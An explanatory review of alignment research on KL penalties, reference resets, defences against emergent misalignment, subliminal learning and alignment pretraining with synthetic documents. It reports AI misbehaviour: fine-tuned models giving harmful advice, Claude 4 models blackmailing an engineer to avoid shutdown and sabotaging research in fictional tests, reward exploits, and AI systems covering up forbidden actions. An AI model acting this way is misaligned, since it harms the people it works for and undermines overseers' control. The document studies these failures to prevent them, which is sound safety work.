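Reward model quality also seems to matter. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, resets did slightly worse than a fixed penalty for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse for the 3-billion-parameter model (49.2% against 52.8%). The researchers repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new SFT and reward models each time. Resets beat the fixed penalty only in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. Three runs are weak evidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if resets improve optimisation and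 weaken protection against a bad reward.

### What a moving reference no longer guarantees

Limiting how far the policy can move from its current reference only weakly limits how far it can end up from the original model. If each round can at most double a response's probability, a response that the original model gave once in a million tries could appear about once in a thousand after ten rounds.

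Resetting the reference also weakens the usual reason for trusting the reward model. After a few resets, the reference may be far from the responses the reward model was trained on, so staying close to the reference may no longer keep the policy where the reward model is most accurate.

Resetting the reference can also make accidental changes permanent. If two responses have the same reward and training happens to shift their relative odds, a penalty with a fixed reference pulls the odds back toward their original value. After a reset, the penalty pulls them toward the shifted value instead. For example, if a model refuses a kind of harmful request 99% of the time and training on other tasks lowers this to 95%, a reset makes 95% the new reference level. Several such changes could remove much of the original safety training even if the reward never favoured harmful answers.

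Some evidence suggests that moving the reference need not make a model less safe. Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses to 150 provocative prompts, and at the best settings Trust Region DPO was rated more harmless than ordinary DPO. However, the policies had trained on data that rewarded harmlessness, so the test doesn't show how moving the reference affects safety when harmlessness isn't rewarded.

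Using two references keeps a link to the original model. If each round reaches its optimum and the rounds continue until the policy stops changing, He and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy implies that

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{w\beta}\right)$$

The policy settles where a single fixed penalty of strength *w*β would put it, no matter how many rounds there are. With β = 1 and *w* = 0.5 in the three-response example, it ends with the good answer at 67% and the exploit at 12%. A policy trained with ordinary resets would reach the same probabilities after two rounds, then keep moving away from the original reference.

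Developers can also update the reward model whenever they reset the reference. The rewards from successive rounds add up in the exponent, so a mistake in one round matters much less if later reward models correct it. Suppose the exploit scores 3 in the first round, but people then rate some of the policy's new responses and the corrected reward model gives the exploit 0 in the next three rounds. After four rounds at β = 1, the good answer reaches about 96%, the habit falls to 4% and the exploit stays near 0.1%. No number of rounds with the original reward model can produce this result. But the correction depends on raters catching the exploit after the first round, when it appears in only about 13 of every 1,000 responses.

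## Using an aligned model as the reference in later fine-tuning

Developers often train an aligned model further, for example to teach it a company's tasks or a new language. They can keep a frozen copy of the aligned model as the reference and penalise KL divergence from it throughout, which helps preserve useful behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. If they instead reset the reference during training, the new reference includes any loss of alignment up to that point. The drawback of the frozen reference is that the penalty applies to useful and arbitrary behaviour alike, so it also discourages harmless changes. How much this matters depends on which prompts the penalty covers.

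### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the first experiments, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look fairly harmless.

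Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of 5,400 examples each: code with hidden security flaws, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the models 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for alignment and coherence. They also asked new questions on the subject of each dataset, where a high rate of bad answers counted in a defence's favour because it showed that the model could still learn a narrow task.

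The main defences work as follows:

- The KL penalty adds β times the KL divergence from the original aligned model to the usual SFT loss. It covers every token of the fine-tuning responses, with β set to 0.1.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.
- Persona vectors push the model's activations in an "evil" direction during training, so the weights have less reason to move that way themselves. Developers remove the push afterwards.
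- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and drops the instruction afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless instruction examples, equal to 5% of the original data. A selective version chooses examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The first three columns of results below are averages over the four datasets. The last two show accuracy on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with swapped operators and questions about Faroese texts.

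| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Swapped operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
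| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Interleaving, selective | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 92% and kept responses coherent, but it nearly halved the rate of bad answers in the trained subject. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% and bad answers in the trained subject from 44.4% to 18.7%.

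Tuning β helped only on the code dataset. There, a β of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no loss of narrow learning. On the legal dataset, the same β left broad misalignment at 18.4%, while a β of 0.3 removed nearly all broad and narrow misalignment. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

### Why the penalty blocked swapped arithmetic

In the easiest version of the swapped-operator task, the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings, so 4 + 2 is 8. Harder versions change all four operators. Ordinary SFT reached accuracies of 30%, 34% and 38% on the three versions, while SFT with the KL penalty reached 0%, 1% and 0%. With the usual meanings of the operators, the penalised model scored 48% and the unpenalised one 37%. So the penalty kept the model from changing how it does arithmetic, but didn't damage the arithmetic it already knew.

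The aligned model assigns almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. If it gives 8 a probability of one in a million, a policy that always answers 8 has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the aligned model at that token.

The loss as written doesn't fully explain a score of zero, however. Suppose that training could set each token's probability freely, and that the reference gives the new answer a probability *q*. The new answer's best probability *p* then satisfies

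$$\frac{1}{p} = \beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

With *q* at one in a million and β at 0.1, *p* is about 69%. If the KL were computed from reference to policy instead, *p* would be about 91%. Either way, the model should have solved some of the problems. It may have failed because its single pass through the data gave it too few steps, or because the code averages the penalty over tokens in a way that makes it stronger than it is in the formula. A smaller β might have worked, but Kaczér and colleagues report this test only at 0.1.

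The Faroese task was different because the aligned model had little to unlearn. If a reference spreads its probability evenly over 20 next words, a model that becomes certain of one of them diverges from the reference by only about 3 nats. The penalty therefore interferes less with learning something new than with reversing something the model is sure of. Most real fine-tuning is probably closer to the Faroese task, but a company whose internal codes or conventions contradict common usage could have the same problem as in the arithmetic task.

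In reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, accuracy improved less as β increased. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1. Persona vectors, at the strength used in the table above, cut accuracy to 38%.

### When the penalty ends

The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding from *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) that a KL penalty suppresses broad misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one subject only, and is more stable. If so, the penalty holds the policy at a solution that training would not otherwise reach, and further training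 without the penalty moves it to the easier one. Unlike rebound towards pretraining, this explanation doesn't require the model to be returning to an earlier state.

How quickly such changes happen can depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

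Keeping a constraint in place throughout fine-tuning may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained some of the model's internal features instead of its outputs, which prevented misalignment during one pass through the data. With continued training, misalignment eventually came back despite the constraint.

Results are more encouraging for a related problem, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers told a teacher model to favour a particular animal, had it write solutions to maths problems, and removed any that mentioned the animal. Student models trained on these solutions still became more likely to name that animal as their favourite. The researchers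 then added a KL penalty toward the original student, keeping it at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and reducing it to zero by the end of the third. This cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23 points to 22. Applying the penalty only in the last pass worked less well than a constant penalty.

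So a temporary penalty can have a lasting effect, at least until the end of the same training run. But the traits were mostly animal preferences, which didn't help the student solve maths problems. Examples of bad medical advice keep pushing the model toward misbehaviour throughout training, so relaxing the penalty would be riskier with that kind of data.

### Penalising change only on alignment data

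Kaczér and colleagues measured KL on the fine-tuning data, which is where the model is supposed to change. The behaviour they wanted to protect was on other prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show why this matters. Suppose that the aligned model's responses to a set of alignment prompts are exactly what its developers want, and measure a model's alignment by the average log-probability it gives to such responses. The alignment lost in fine-tuning is then

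$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{aligned}}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

where *x* ranges over the alignment prompts only. A penalty on the fine-tuning data can reduce this loss only indirectly, because the same weights produce responses to both kinds of prompt. The assumption that the aligned model is perfect is unrealistic, but the formula does identify the prompts on which divergence matters.

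Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming to make it misbehave only on medical questions. One method mixed about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest responses into the training data. Another trained on the medical data alone and penalised KL divergence from the original model on those 300 examples.

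Mixing in the examples slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty didn't remove this trade-off, but it was one of the two methods tested that handled it best, along with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses. Azarbal and colleagues note that another group had independently found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data.

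The size of the gap surprised one commenter, who pointed out that the two methods should be similar if the examples come from the reference model. SFT on the reference's own responses lowers the average loss only by reducing the KL divergence from reference to policy, so mixing them in acts as a noisy KL penalty. But the 300 responses came from elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues replied that mixing taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the penalty used the same text to keep the model's predictions close to the original's. Some of the responses were also not very aligned, because they had only needed to be better than an alternative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty works better than mixing when the examples are mediocre, but weaker evidence that it does when they are good.

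Results from Kaczér and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model partly support this explanation. When the aligned model wrote the interleaved responses itself, 1.8% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 7.4% when the responses came from the existing dataset. Broad misalignment was about the same in both cases, at 5.1% and 5.2%.

A penalty on separate alignment data should also make swapped arithmetic easier to learn, because the model would no longer be penalized for answering 8. Neither team tested this.

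### Which prompts the penalty should cover

The alignment data has to resemble the situations where problems would appear. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant agreed. The model got better at maths but also began to agree with wrong answers, including on medical questions and capital cities. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capitals. A KL penalty on this data looked promising, though the results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers tested different kinds of alignment data, only examples about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors.

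Applying a KL penalty to more prompts is a disadvantage when the new behaviour is supposed to generalise. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compares methods in nine setups where the training data showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and both could generalise. In one, the model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports written in French, and the goal was for it to speak French without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples did worst overall among the existing methods, even with the best of three β values for each setup. The averages have wide confidence intervals, but the result makes sense because the original model answers ordinary English requests in English, so the penalty discourages French as well as bad advice. Riché and colleagues argue that such penalties look good in tests of emergent misalignment partly because any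 method that limits generalisation does well on those tests.

A narrower penalty could avoid some of this drawback. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to tokens related to safety. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) limits movement only along a direction associated with the unwanted trait. In an experiment where a malicious teacher model wrote sequences of numbers, this cut the student's misaligned responses from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Unlike a general KL penalty, this method requires developers to know which trait they are worried about.

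Tests of these methods need to include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good chat responses, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%. Training on good examples after the insecure code also left misalignment that code-related prompts could trigger. They didn't test KL penalties, but a penalty applied only to ordinary conversations could also leave misalignment that such prompts trigger.

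The best-supported choice is therefore to keep the aligned model as a fixed reference and penalise divergence from it mainly on prompts where its behaviour should not change. Some of these prompts should look like the new task but require the old behaviour, such as a harmful request written as a coding problem. The task examples need a much weaker penalty, or none, if they contradict answers to which the aligned model gives high probability. Developers should first check the aligned model's responses to the chosen prompts, because the penalty will also preserve any bad behaviour in them.

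## Changing the prior by changing pretraining

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths, so developers may do better to improve the pretrained prior before preference training. In recent experiments, training on documents about well-behaved AI systems made models much less likely to choose harmful actions, and the benefit lasted through SFT, DPO and some reinforcement learning. The experiments did not test reinforcement learning that rewards those harmful actions.

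### Filtering, labelling and adding text

The simplest method is filtering. Developers use a classifier or a list of blocked terms to flag unwanted documents, remove them, and train the model on the rest. The drawback is that the model learns less about the removed subjects, including what bad behaviour looks like.

A second method keeps the unwanted text but labels it. Korbak and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) was an early attempt to bring human preferences into pretraining, and this method, conditional training, came out of that work:

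1. Score each passage of the training text with a classifier or reward model.
2. Put a "good" marker before passages that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others.
3. Pretrain as usual on the marked text.
4. When using the model, start its response with the "good" marker.

If the model learns the marked text perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each response after the marker:

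$$\pi(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(y)\, P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Conditional training targets *P*(*y*|good) without any reinforcement learning. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, this distribution is the optimal policy at β = 1 for a reward of log *P*(good|*y*). Filtering the pretraining data with the same classifier targets the same distribution, but conditional training also lets the model learn from the bad text.

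In the three-response example, suppose the classifier marks the bad habit as good 20% of the time, the good answer 90% and the exploit 95%. After the "good" marker, the model gives the habit 34% of the time instead of 70%, the good answer 66% and the exploit 0.2%. The exploit stays rare even though the classifier marks it as good most often, because conditioning can't make any response more than 1/*P*(good) times as likely, about 2.4 times here. This cap also keeps very rare good answers rare, as it does with a quantilizer.

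Starting conditional training early seems to help. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers this work, compares models on prompts designed to provoke bad responses. Using conditional training throughout pretraining always beat using it for only the final 330 million tokens, and usually beat using it for only the final 1.6 billion.

The third method adds model-written documents to the training data. Developers choose situations where an AI system's behaviour matters and have language models write many documents in which an AI handles them well. A small amount can have a large effect because a model's predictions about a subject depend mostly on text about that subject. If ordinary web pages rarely describe an AI deciding whether to resist being shut down, the new documents can supply most of what the model learns about that decision, even if they make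 up only 1% of the training data.

### An experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test the effects of filtering and adding documents. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about dangerous AI might behave like the AI in them when told it is an AI assistant. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining.

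The filtered model's blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. They also trained two models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres, and explained why the AI had not acted differently.

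To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would be useful for almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not in the other 1,503.

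| Model | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations | Average ability score after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | not given |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence that either model had learned to prefer misaligned actions. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, though the blocklist removed neutral discussion as well as negative. The aligned documents had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the results don't show that the models would behave well as agents.

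All four models then received the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents. This is a somewhat unfair test of post-training, because its safety examples mostly covered refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic text, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch.

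After post-training, the model trained on extra misaligned documents was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may help later training target that behaviour. This could help explain why adding aligned documents worked better than filtering. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered data contained almost no discussion of such choices.

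The aligned documents reduced the average score on seven ability tests by about 4 points. Scores fell by 11 points on easy science questions and on a test of physical common sense, but did not change on instruction following. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Adding the documents late did less harm to the model's abilities. One version added them only in midtraining, and another in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both had an average ability score of 0.47, although their scores on a broad test of knowledge fell from 0.53 to 0.47. The version with the extra final stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the model trained on aligned documents throughout. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Starting sooner worked better in the earlier results on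 conditional training, but those came from adversarial prompts, which are a harder test than choosing between two stated options. For developers who already have a base model, late training is probably more practical.

### Teaching Claude about its constitution

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Anthropic's Claude models on similar documents. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, but in these tests the model acted as an agent with tools. The researchers concluded that a model tends to fall back on its pretrained prior in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In this case, it may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They cited as evidence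 that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

To change the prior, the researchers continued training a base model on synthetic documents and then fine-tuned it on general chats. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Others were stories about AI systems behaving well, none specifically about blackmail. With a large, carefully made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations calmly. The researchers don't know whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

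These results show that changing the prior can reduce misbehaviour, but they don't prove that the prior caused it, because new training can correct a fault whatever its source.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of examples for SFT. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, or 1% with more data. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas of their own worked about as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved the model's results on a broader audit, which training on imitations of the test did not reliably do. Training on explanations of why an action is right therefore seems to generalise better than training on demonstrations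 alone.

Anthropic has used these methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in these tests. However, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also pointed to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

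The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training generalises much better than other training, but they didn't find that any of it generalises everywhere, and they warn that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in other situations. But Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had been using the improved methods for some time, which makes it harder to treat those methods as a general solution.

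### Whether post-training selects a character

One explanation for these results is that a base model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Researchers at Anthropic call this *the persona selection model* in a 2026 post of that name. It concerns which of a model's old behaviours training brings out, rather than how strongly the model tends to keep them, which is what elasticity describes.

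In its formal version, each training example works as evidence about which character is responding:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{example}) \propto P(\text{character})\; P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{character})$$

Suppose a base model assigns a 94% probability to the assistant being a competent, honest programmer, 5% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. These programmers insert an unrequested security flaw in 0.1%, 5% and 50% of their programs, respectively. After one example with such a flaw, the probabilities become 11% for honest, 30% for careless and 59% for malicious. The assistant now seems malicious in general, so it also gives bad answers about medicine or history. This would explain emergent misalignment, and also why telling the model to write insecure code reduces the effect, since an honest programmer would follow that instruction too.

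Some of the evidence comes from models that generalise in similarly odd ways. A model trained to use outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example claiming that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This suggests one way documents about Claude could change how Claude acts.

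Researchers studying versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment found an internal feature that controlled much of the misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another team found that base models already have a direction in their internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. But Anthropic concedes in its post that reused features may be easier to interpret, so researchers may find them more often than new ones.

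A critic in the forum discussion of *the persona selection model* argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on it had not caused broader misbehaviour, supporters could have said the model had learned to be careless. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples were too blatant to look like ordinary mistakes, and that the theory only requires misbehaviour to become more common than it was before. The critic disputed how blatant the examples were but agreed that the bird names were harder to explain away.

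If malicious programmers in the calculation above inserted flaws in only 5% of their programs, as careless ones do, the odds of careless to malicious would stay at 5 to 1. After many examples, the assistant would have an 83% probability of being careless and a 17% probability of being malicious. The probability of malice would still be much higher than the original 1%, as the author's reply requires. But the theory predicts anything from a modest effect to a very large one, depending on probabilities that nobody has measured, so the critic's request for advance predictions is reasonable.

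The theory's supporters are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. They don't rule out that post-training creates new goals or habits that don't belong to any character in the training text. One commenter suggested that GPT-4o's skill at keeping users engaged might be an example.

### What a better prior changes for a KL penalty

A better reference lets developers use a stronger penalty. In the three-response example, the good answer is the most common only if β is between about 0.35 and 1.18. If better pretraining swapped the shares of the habit and the good answer, making them about 30% and 70%, the good answer would be the most common at any β above about 0.31. The upper limit disappears because the penalty no longer favours the habit, but the lower limit hardly changes because the exploit is as rare as before and still earns the highest reward.

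The prior's effect on the optimal policy depends on β. The aligned documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, which lowers the log-odds of a misaligned choice by about 2.1. Under a KL penalty, this has the same effect as lowering the reward for that choice by 2.1β. The table treats the two rates as a reference model's probabilities of choosing the misaligned action on a single question, and shows the optimal policy's probability of choosing it.

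| Reward and penalty | Reference at 45% | Reference at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, any β | 45% | 9% |
| Misaligned action earns 1 more, β = 1 | 69% | 21% |
| Misaligned action earns 1 more, β = 0.25 | 98% | 84% |
| Misaligned action earns 1 more, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a better prior helps most where the actions earn equal reward, and least where the wrong action earns more and the penalty is weak. Several recent recipes for reasoning models set β to 0.001 or less, and at that level a mistaken reward would outweigh any realistic improvement in the prior.

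The penalty also has to measure distance from the improved model. If developers added the documents but kept an older model as the reference, the penalty would pull the policy back toward the older model's behavior on any prompt where it applied. Ordinary DPO usually avoids this problem because its reference is the SFT model, which already has the better prior.

Better documents also wouldn't rule out simple, unlikely acts like the silent teacher's empty replies, which reinforcement learning could still make common.

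### Whether the gains survive heavy reinforcement learning

The best evidence that the gains survive reinforcement learning comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. But the reward in these tasks favoured the same behaviour as the documents, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack its reward in tasks that encourage it.

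Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They found that the benefit survived further fine-tuning on harmless data, but the aligned documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment when later training used narrowly harmful examples. That experiment is the closest test so far of what happens when later training works against the improved prior.

Without a penalty, a better prior mostly delays the problem. For example, a policy might have one adjustable score for each of two actions and earn a reward only for the misaligned one. If the policy initially chooses that action 9% of the time instead of 45%, it needs about 1.5 times as many small training steps to choose it 95% of the time. A better prior would protect the policy for much longer if it made the action so rare that training almost never sampled it, but at 9%, a group of 16 responses has a 78% chance of including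 it at least once.

In the discussion of the persona selection post, another commenter expected large amounts of reinforcement learning to distort the assistant's character gradually instead of replacing it with a different one from pretraining. For example, a model might start with an ordinary idea of honesty and learn exceptions because they help it finish tasks. If so, good characters in the pretraining data would give the model a better starting point but wouldn't determine where it ends up. The post treats this as an open question.

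Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could train all four variants on the same exploitable reward, with and without a KL penalty toward each model's starting point. If the models end up equally misaligned without the penalty but still differ in misalignment with it, developers who improve the prior would have a stronger reason to keep the penalty.
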